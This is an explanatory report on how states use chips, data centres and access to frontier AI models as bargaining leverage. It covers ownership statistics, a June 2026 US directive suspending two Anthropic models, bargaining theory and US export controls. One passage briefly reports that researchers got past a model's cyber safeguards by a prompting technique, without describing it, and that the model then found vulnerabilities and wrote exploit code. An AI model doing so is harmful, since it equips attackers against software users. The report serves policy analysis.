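# How states use chips, data centres and spare computing capacity as bargaining power in AI

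## Who controls computing power and who can cut off access to AI models

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. It comes from specialised chips, such as Google's TPUs and the graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The strongest models come from a handful of American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Users in other countries reach those models over the internet, on terms that the companies or the US government can change. That dependence has made compute a subject of diplomacy. Some governments withhold chips from rivals, while others try to attract data centres or consider selling spare computing capacity in return for guaranteed continued access to the best models for their firms and citizens. How much bargaining power this gives them depends on who controls the chips,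 data centres and models, and who can cut off access to them.

Developers, the companies that build frontier models (the most capable of their time), need compute for training and inference. In training, chips process vast amounts of data to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In inference, chips use the finished weights to answer a user's request. Training is a single, very large computation, while inference continues for as long as people use the model, often on many copies at once. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without permission. Woodward and Rogoyski observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in publishing their models' weights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their best models, so foreign users need someone else's permission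 to use them.

### One request, from an office to a data centre

Suppose a clerk in Lisbon asks Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, to check a contract for errors. The request goes to Anthropic's own service or to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power from its data centres. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the cloud providers that offer the model. The service checks the clerk's account, and then classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag dangerous requests, process the text. If they flag it, a weaker model answers. Otherwise Fable 5 answers, running on chips in a data centre, perhaps in Virginia or Ireland.

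An office clerk who uses an AI model through an online service receives only its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. When the service stops, the office keeps its old answers but has no way to produce new ones.

Several parties could have stopped the request. Anthropic could close the account, bar the country or withdraw the model. The cloud provider could refuse to serve the customer or Anthropic. The host state, where the data centre stands, could close the building or cut its power, though Anthropic could then send the request to another data centre with room for it. The US government could order any American company handling the request to stop serving the clerk, wherever the chips are. Moving the data centre to Lisbon would not remove that US power. Portugal would be able to switch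 the machines off, but would have very little power to make Anthropic keep its model on them.

This list leaves out chipmakers and their suppliers because they can limit only future capacity. Chips already installed in a data centre keep working if the manufacturer stops deliveries.

### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

Skilled people build AI from three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can act most effectively on compute. Anyone who has data, algorithms or trained models can copy them at almost no cost, and the original owner keeps the original. A chip, however, is a physical object and can be in only one country's data centre at a time.

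Their argument rests on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large-scale AI takes thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because the owner of a physical machine can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because engineers can measure and report how much computation a set of chips performs. Its supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) provides newer evidence of this concentration. It attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and finds that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

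Sastry and colleagues described these properties of computing power with regulation in mind, but they also matter to a state that wants to bargain. Excludability and concentration give the state leverage, because it can threaten to withhold only what it can keep from others, and the threat works only if the other side cannot buy elsewhere. Detectability and quantifiability matter more once there is a deal, because they let both sides check that the promised chips exist and are running.

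In practice these properties hold less well than the list suggests, as smuggling shows. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, yet the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, and is used to add up chips of different makes.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Buyers evidently got round the restrictions, and the top of the range is more than five times the bottom, which suggests that smuggled chips are hard to detect and count. A finished data centre is much harder to hide than a crate of servers. Sastry and colleagues themselves list diversion and evasion among the weaknesses of compute controls, along with progress in algorithms, which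 lets later developers reach the same result with fewer chips.

### Where the chips stand and who owns them

The world's AI compute reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents by Stanford HAI's count, after growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, about 70% of the stock is less than a year old. A country's share therefore depends mostly on its recent purchases and can change fast.

The most widely used figures give the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union under 5%. They are largely based on a dataset of AI supercomputers, which Epoch AI used to estimate the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15% as of May 2025. The European figure comes from *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG that credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve and leaves 5% for the rest of the world. The dataset covers only an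 estimated 10–20% of global AI supercomputer performance, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes it and considers its overall distribution broadly representative. In a 2026 note, Federal Reserve staff treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate based on customs records and domestic production data. Of all AI compute since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves 18% for the rest of the world, compared with about 10% in the older figures. The two estimates use different data, so they don't show that China's share fell from 15% to 10%. Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries control about 90% of the compute behind frontier systems, which now looks somewhat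 high judging by where the chips are.

China's share also depends on the unit. H100-equivalents measure computation. Gigawatts measure the electricity that data centres can draw, and since Huawei's chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's, a measurement in gigawatts flatters China. Suppose China had 11% of the world's gigawatts, and its chips did half as much work per watt as everyone else's. Its share of computation would be

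0.11 × 0.5 ÷ (0.11 × 0.5 + 0.89) ≈ 6%.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes its 11% estimate from Epoch AI's records of chip owners. The factor of one half is only an illustration, and the true penalty depends on how much of China's chip stock is Nvidia hardware, smuggled or otherwise. Comparing the 11% with the 10% from customs records doesn't reveal the penalty either, because the 11% counts chips by owner and the 10% counts them by location.

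AI chips are often located outside their owner's home country. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By coincidence, this nearly equals the 72% located in the United States. The 71% includes these companies' chips abroad, such as those in a Microsoft data centre in Sweden, while the 72% includes chips in the United States that belong to other companies, such as SpaceX's in Tennessee. American companies as a whole must own more than 71%, since others besides these five also buy chips.

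Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to know who uses them. Epoch AI notes in its ownership data that most frontier developers train and run their models on chips they do not own. It also estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. This matters for middle powers, meaning economically significant states, other than the United States and China, that have no frontier developer of their own. Such a state can host a lot of compute without owning any of it, or own a lot without having a frontier model to run on it.

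### How a user abroad loses a model

A developer may decline to sell access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to the company, had on its own found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and released it to select partners (Harvey, 2026, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*). Its Project Glasswing programme gives these partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, access for defensive cybersecurity, so that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. A foreign bank or ministry outside the programme could not buy access.

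Capacity may also run short. Every answer occupies chips for a moment, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe material shortages of AI processors and memory. When requests exceed what the chips can serve, a developer has to raise prices, set limits or prioritise some customers, and one under political pressure might well favour customers at home. This is plausible, but there is no clear case of it so far. Usage limits themselves are ordinary. When Fable 5 came back after the interruption described below, Anthropic let subscribers on most plans spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, then moved them to usage credits. Anthropic set these limits by plan and price, and setting them by billing country would be no harder.

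The remaining way is a government order, of which June 2026 supplied the first full example.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

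On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Legally, this was a licence requirement, so Anthropic would need the department's permission before giving any foreign national access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

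Americans also lost access to the models. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, so it could not distinguish a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago, whom the order covered, from an American in the same office. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski stress, without any contractual remedy.

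Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It argued that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic says its later tests showed that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral party, but if the tests are right, the order denied America's allies a capability that anyone could already get from a Chinese company.

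The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, confidentially, that a particular export now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two authorities behind the letter. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The regulation applies to specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries. The bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests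 that the bureau did not already have it.

Much depends on whether a model's answer counts as a "release" of technology. Commerce's best argument that it does would be distillation, in which a rival sends a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, eventually obtaining the technology. Harvard Law Review's essay counters that the same regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. If laborious extraction does not turn object code into a release, it is hard to see why it should do so for a model's answers. The essay's argument seems better supported by the text of the rules.

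Anthropic obeyed the order the evening it was issued, and later challenges to it made no practical difference in June. On June 18, members of Congress asked Commerce for the order's factual and legal basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. The head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. By then the blackout had ended. A foreign customer who waits for an American court to rule will usually wait longer than this blackout lasted.

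The US government lifted the licence requirement in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 was still restricted. On June 30 Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models in a further letter from Lutnick, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. Access to Mythos 5 was restored first for the American organisations. On June 30 Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to extend access to the other Glasswing partners, domestic and international. For some days, then,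 domestic customers did have priority, because of a government decision rather than a shortage of chips.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. In the same announcement, it promised the government expanded early access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt reports of serious ways around its safeguards, and an allocation of compute for testing and research. There is no public evidence that these promises were a condition for restoring access, though the timing suggests they may have been.

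### Approval of new models since June

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and then design a framework through which developers may voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for it. The order also expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

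OpenAI, the next company to release a frontier model, offered GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said that the company had planned an open launch but the government had asked for the limited one. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes the two cases together as the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, without explicit authority from Congress. A commentator at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same view by June 26 in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

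The critics seem right about the effect, though formally there has been only one licence requirement, which Commerce withdrew after eighteen days, and one request, which OpenAI was apparently free to refuse. OpenAI launched its restricted preview exactly two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off its best models, and no developer's lawyers could have advised that refusing was free of risk. The lack of a formal system is, if anything, worse for other countries. A licensing statute would normally include published criteria and some means of appeal, and an ally could lobby for an exemption. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the government's approach in June as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

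The framework has not supplied those rules, at least not in public. The White House met its August 1 deadline but declined to disclose what the document contains or who has seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and in mid-October, when Conner wrote about it for the legal publication Lawfare (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks which models the framework covers and whether it precludes sharing them with foreign governments. Until US officials answer these questions, a government negotiating with an American developer for access to its next model cannot be sure that the developer is free to promise that access.

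## When control over compute gives bargaining power

States used trade to put pressure on one another long before AI. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), prompted by Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War. Hirschman traced power to differences in the size and make-up of countries' trade, according to the summary in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025). Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and these make up 2% of the neighbour's imports. If the trade stops, the small country loses half its export income, while the neighbour has to replace only 2% of its imports. Both countries gain from the trade, but only the neighbour can threaten to end it without risking a large loss.

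Adam Smith expected free trade to run through so many small channels that no country need worry about losing one. Hirschman devised an index to measure how concentrated trade was. It adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a single supplier scores 100² = 10,000 and four equal ones score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to the AI supply chain. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud services 1,410, both below the 1,800 at which US agencies consider a market highly concentrated. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip, scores 8,100, and the machines that print the finest circuits score the maximum of 10,000.

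Models and cloud services look competitive on this index because Akimitsu counts companies. A foreign government has more reason to count countries, since the US government can give the same order to every American supplier at once. The five American companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute would then count as one supplier and add 71² ≈ 5,000 to the index. This comparison is rough because owning AI compute is not quite the same market as selling cloud services. Counting countries is also closer to what Hirschman intended. Clayton and colleagues note that economists kept using the index to measure competition between firms and largely forgot that it was about the power of states.

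Hirschman's small country depends directly on its neighbour, but Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that a state can also gain power by controlling a point that other countries' dealings pass through. Networks of payments or information tend to grow around a few hubs, because people join the network that others already use and large operators have lower costs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman call using a hub in these ways "weaponized interdependence".

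Besides authority over the hub, a state needs domestic laws and institutions that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, with the internet. The United States and its allies could obtain information from SWIFT and have countries excluded from it. Washington also obtained a great deal of information from American internet companies, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off from the internet.

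The United States clearly has jurisdiction over frontier models, and Anthropic's immediate compliance with the June directive suggests that US institutions were also sufficient in practice. A host state is in a weaker position, because its data centre is not a hub if the developer can send the work elsewhere.

Other countries control some hubs. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Farrell and Newman argued that the United States now has to defend itself against the methods it used on others. Farrell's blog post *The twilight of tech unilateralism* cites Secretary of State Marco Rubio's complaint that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths.

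### What each side can get from an agreement

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger formalise these ideas in economics. They define power as the ability to make a government or firm do something it would not otherwise do. Their central condition, the participation constraint, is that the target complies only if complying leaves it at least as well off as refusing. The most anyone can demand is therefore the gap between what the target gets by agreeing and what it gets by refusing (its fallback). A threat widens the gap by worsening the fallback, and an offer widens it by making agreement better.

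An example with invented numbers shows how a developer's alternatives limit what a host can charge. A data centre site is worth $100 million a year to a developer before it pays the host. The developer's next-best site, in another country, would leave it with $70 million a year after all payments. The host could earn $10 million a year by selling the same land and electricity to someone else. Together the two sides have $100 million a year if they agree and $80 million if they don't, so agreeing gains them $20 million. If they split that gain equally, each gets $10 million more than its fallback, which leaves the host with $20 million and the developer with $80 million.

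However well the host negotiates, it cannot get more than 30, the difference between its site and the developer's next-best one. If it asked for 31, the developer would do better to build elsewhere. In general, if the site is worth *V*, the developer's fallback is *d*, the host's is *h*, and the host gets a share *s* of the joint gain, then

host's receipts = *h* + *s*(*V* − *d* − *h*).

In the cases below, the site is always worth 100 and the two sides always split the gain equally. Only the fallbacks change.

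| Invented case | Developer's fallback | Host's fallback | Joint gain | Host receives | Developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| The rival site improves | 85 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| The rival site faces delays | 40 | 10 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| Another buyer bids for the host's electricity | 70 | 25 | 5 | 27.5 | 72.5 |

In the second case, the host loses more than a third of its receipts because another country has made a better offer, even though the host's site is as good as before. In the third, the host gains because another country's electricity grid is slow. A government that wants to know its bargaining power therefore has to study its competitors at least as closely as its own land and power stations.

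Competing hosts can also harm one another unintentionally. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) ask when a dominant state does better to press foreign firms than their government. One advantage of pressing firms is that each considers only what it would lose itself by giving in. In their example, European firms drop a Chinese technology that is more useful the more firms adopt it, so every firm that gives in leaves the rest with a worse alternative to complying. The firms' government would take that harm into account. Hosts are much like those firms. A country that approves a data centre on ordinary terms considers its own gain, but not that its approval improves the developer's fallback in negotiations with every other host. Chatham House, the British policy institute, suggests that states too weak to bargain alone pool their resources and negotiate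 together, which would reduce this competition.

### How much a good substitute changes

The host in the example faces a buyer with other sites to choose from. Countries that buy AI from the United States have fewer alternatives, and Clayton and colleagues give a formula for how much that costs them. In their simplest model, if a dominant state cuts off inputs that make up a share Ω of a country's spending, the country's loss is

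β ÷ (σ − 1) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − Ω)).

Here σ, which must be above 1, measures how easily the country can replace one input with another. β, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how output grows as the country uses more inputs. The loss is a change in the logarithm of the country's output, so comparisons between losses matter more than the individual figures. Raising σ from 2 to 5 cuts the loss to a quarter of its size.

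The effect of Ω is less obvious, because the first ten points of alternative supply reduce power much more than later ones. In an economy that buys only AI services, the logarithm is about 3.0 if the United States can cut off 95% of them and 1.9 if it can cut off 85%, so ten percentage points of independent supply remove over a third of American power. Going from 50% to 40% lowers the logarithm only from 0.69 to 0.51. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) conclude in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that countries could gain much of the security they want with only a little diversification.

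That conclusion is encouraging for a middle power, but it depends on the alternative being a reasonable substitute. Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that a weaker model is one. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), written for Australia's United States Studies Centre, argues that a model good enough for a task in isolation falls short when competitors or attackers have a stronger one. Both views can be right, because σ depends on the use. A clerk checking a contract could probably switch to a published Chinese model and lose little, while a bank defending its network against someone with the newest American model could lose a great deal.

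For physical inputs, the danger is losing supply rather than paying more. Akimitsu points out that an input such as gallium is a tiny part of a product's cost. If gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold price rise adds less than 1%, but without gallium the manufacturer may be unable to make the chip. A state that controls such an input therefore has little to gain from a modest export tax and much more to gain from being able to cut off supply.

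### Merchant's tests for an asset

Merchant proposes three tests of whether what a country supplies to the AI industry gives it leverage over the United States. First, the asset must be critical, meaning that the United States values it and other parts of the supply chain stop working without it. Second, it must resist substitution, meaning that engineers cannot redesign the technology to avoid needing it. Third, it must be scarce, meaning that the country is the sole or primary source and the United States is unlikely to soon find other suppliers or produce it at home.

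Computing power is hard to substitute, because more efficient algorithms have not reduced the total demand for it, but that does not make any particular country's data centres scarce. Merchant finds that Australia passes the first two tests for compute but fails the third, scarcity, as long as it aims only to be a regional centre for inference. The large American cloud providers have disclosed investment commitments of about US$36.2 billion in India, US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$16.5 billion in Australia, and several other Asian countries also host substantial infrastructure. Merchant thinks Australia could do better by hosting the training of frontier models, because the United States would accept fewer countries as hosts for that work.

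In the bargaining example, a critical asset makes *V* large, while scarcity and resistance to substitution keep *d* low. Merchant treats scarcity as close to a threshold, but in the example a host can gain something from any advantage over the next-best site. An asset that fails Merchant's test may still secure a discount on inference or faster delivery of chips, but it is unlikely to secure guaranteed access to every future model.

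States that are not allies of the United States, or that keep their options open between it and China, must also pass a fourth test, which Merchant calls credible restriction. They must be able to make a believable threat to withhold the asset. For a close ally like Australia, Merchant considers such a threat "not just unnecessary but incoherent", because the asset is valuable to the United States as part of a trusted relationship. The alternative is what Merchant calls cooperative leverage, which is bargaining power that comes from being indispensable and trusted.

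### Threatening

Suppose the host in the earlier example already has one of the developer's data centres, and threatens to close it unless the developer agrees to terms for the new site. The developer's fallback drops from 70 to 40. If closing the old data centre would cost the host nothing, the host now receives 35 instead of 20. If closing it would cost the host 10 in lost income, the host's own fallback drops to zero and it receives 30. But if the developer's home government would also retaliate, bringing the host's total loss from closure to 40, the host's fallback drops to −30. The joint gain is then 100 − 40 + 30 = 90, and the host receives −30 + 45 = 15, which is less than the 20 it would have received without making the threat.

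With an equal split, a threat benefits the side making it only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. A middle power would find it difficult to make such a threat against the United States. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) finds that a dominant state's power comes mainly from joint threats, which punish a refusal in one area by cutting ties in several others. Washington can combine threats over chips, access to the dollar and much else, whereas a host country may have only one data centre to bargain with. American technology agreements already link separate areas in this way. Merchant notes that the US–UK technology deal depended on progress in unrelated trade talks, so the United States could suspend the deal over those talks.

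The other side also has to believe the threat. Closing a data centre hurts both parties, so the host may decide against it when the time comes. Clayton and colleagues observe that a dominant state can overcome this problem because it threatens many countries over many years, and if it lets one off, the others will expect the same treatment. A middle power with two or three large data centres has far fewer chances to build a reputation for carrying out its threats.

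Even a successful threat weakens later ones, because targets prepare for them. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, firms that expect a cut-off move production home in advance. Offers of a benefit prompt less of this preparation, since they leave the target's fallback unchanged. A developer that has given in to one host will probably build its next data centre elsewhere. Under the logarithmic relationship described earlier, that first alternative removes a large part of the power that made the threat work.

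### Being useful

These drawbacks make Merchant's cooperative approach attractive, and it works in the simple example. If the host improves its site, raising its value from 100 to 110, the joint gain rises from 20 to 30 and the host receives 25 instead of 20. The developer is also better off, and the host has not threatened anyone.

The result changes if the developer can have the benefit without an agreement, because being useful gives a party bargaining power only if it can refuse. Suppose the host wants the investment so much that it will approve the data centre at the ordinary price of 10 whatever happens in the talks. The developer's fallback is then 90, the host's is 10, and the joint gain is zero. Raising the site's value to 110 raises the developer's fallback to 100 and leaves the host's at 10, so the developer gets the whole increase.

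Merchant is right that an ally need not openly threaten to withhold cooperation, but goes too far in treating the ability to withhold it as unnecessary. Merchant's own proposals rely on that ability, since one would make approval of American data centres conditional on promises about inference capacity in Australia. The main precedent also relies on it. This is AUKUS, the defence pact through which Australia gets advanced military technology from the United States and Britain. Merchant attributes that access to trust built over decades and not to any threat, but Australia could have declined to host American forces, and both it and the United States knew this.

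The June directive suggests that trust alone does not guarantee an ally's access. It made no exception for Australians, even though Australia hosts American forces and shares intelligence with the United States. The directive was only a partial test, because it was short-lived, it arose from one security concern, and no ally is known to have had a guarantee to invoke. Merchant cites it as proof that the United States is willing to put its own access ahead of its allies' access.

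A dominant state may still have reasons to offer something in return for what it could take. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* provides the best one. In its basic model, countries that expect coercion build their own alternatives and stop using the dominant state's services, which leaves everyone worse off. If the dominant state can bind itself to use less coercion, for instance through an international organisation, the others stay in its network and it ends up with more power than before. Washington could apply this to AI by promising allies stable access so that they don't turn to Chinese models. But the argument supports restraint towards all foreign customers, not a special reward for the country that hosted the data centre, and it requires a promise that the next administration cannot easily withdraw.

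A mutually beneficial arrangement need not be generous. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) cites the political scientist Stephen Krasner's point that a dominant state can choose, from all the arrangements that make every country better off, the one closest to what it wants for itself. In the example, it would choose a low *s*. If the host gets a tenth of the joint gain instead of half, it receives 12, just enough to make the agreement worth signing.

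Chatham House uses "alignment" to mean full commitment to one superpower, and describes it as a bet that the superpower will remain willing and able to provide access. Chatham House advises states to put the terms in writing, including when either side may suspend them, and to keep a way out. In the model, a way out improves the state's fallback, which helps it in the negotiation even if it never leaves.

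### Indispensability instead of self-sufficiency

A state can strengthen its bargaining position by building what it now buys from abroad, which improves its own fallback, or by making itself harder for others to replace. Shamir and Negele (2025), in *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, advise the European Union to choose the second approach. They call it "strategic indispensability" and contrast it with "sovereignty across the stack", meaning European control of every layer from chips to models. The two researchers wrote for RAND Europe, a non-profit research organisation, in response to a European Commission consultation on a planned law to expand the EU's computing capacity.

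Shamir and Negele argue that European-owned data centres would not make Europe self-sufficient. Such a data centre in Sweden would still need American-designed processors, as well as foreign packaging and networking equipment. Frontier developers might keep using cloud providers elsewhere, and the profits might leave Europe. Shamir and Negele therefore want Europe to build AI data centres so that it has something to offer in negotiations over access to chips and frontier models. They argue that chips in Europe help even if foreign companies own them, because the chips come partly under European law. They concede that American rules could limit this advantage, since the United States applies its export controls to some foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

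The weak point in Shamir and Negele's argument is the move from sovereignty to indispensability, which they list among their assumptions. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines able to print the finest circuits, is close to indispensable. But the EU has under 5% of the world's AI compute, and even the share of world capacity that Shamir and Negele propose as a target would make Europe only one of several large suppliers. Buyers would find it hard to replace only while the others had no spare capacity. Shamir and Negele do not estimate what a developer would give up for European capacity or how quickly it could find the same capacity elsewhere.

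Their second argument does not depend on bargaining. European firms and public services will need far more inference as they adopt AI, whoever develops the models. If the data centres turn out to give Europe little bargaining power, it can still use them for this inference, provided somebody is willing to supply the models or has published the weights.

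## How the United States uses chip exports and remote access

A Malaysian company that wants to fill a data centre with Nvidia's newest chips needs an export licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even if the chips come straight from a factory in Taiwan. BIS can refuse the licence or ask for something in return for granting it. Washington began in 2022 by using licences to keep chips from China. It later tried to set terms for data centres worldwide, then dropped that approach and negotiated individual deals instead. In November 2026 it turned to the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

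### How an export licence works

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their performance. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The main US control on chip exports starts at a total processing performance of 4,800. The classifications involved include 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a buyer can't avoid the control by ordering finished servers.

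The United States applies its export regulations to chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers items that foreign factories make using certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Leading chip factories all depend on American software and machines, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip. The version for advanced chips applies whatever the destination, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

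The US also keeps jurisdiction over a chip after its first sale. Sending the chip from Singapore to Thailand is a "reexport". Passing it from one Malaysian company to another, or putting it to a different use within Malaysia, is an "in-country transfer". Either may need a new licence.

The exporter, usually the company that makes or sells the hardware, applies for the licence. BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. Depending on the destination and the chip, officials start with a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or no presumption (case-by-case review). Case-by-case review gives officials the most room to bargain, because the applicant can't predict the answer and has reason to offer more.

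US officials can attach many conditions to a chip export licence, as they do for Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing speed and more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, replaced a presumption of denial for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must show that the computing power it sends will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. It must also confirm that the chips won't go to military, intelligence or weapons users, and describe how the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, BIS also asks for a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

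The rule's text in the Federal Register also requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the United States. *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a summary by the data-centre company Introl, reports a 25% tariff on the sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for the laboratory check, so the government can tax them as imports.

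### From denial to a price list

The United States sought no concessions in return when it first imposed the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued them on October 7, 2022, to cover advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS would normally deny licence applications for exports to China. Nvidia responded by designing chips for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits, including the H800. This chip matched the H100 in processing speed but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

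BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It also began to require licences for chip exports to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Gulf states had money and electricity for data centres but now needed American permission to import the chips, which gave Washington bargaining power.

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule also covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few limits, while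 China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could get almost none. Everyone else, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal, faced caps.

A buyer in the middle tier could import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s. For larger orders, the Biden White House announced a limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country, and offered to double it for governments that aligned their export controls, technology security and clean energy policies with American ones.

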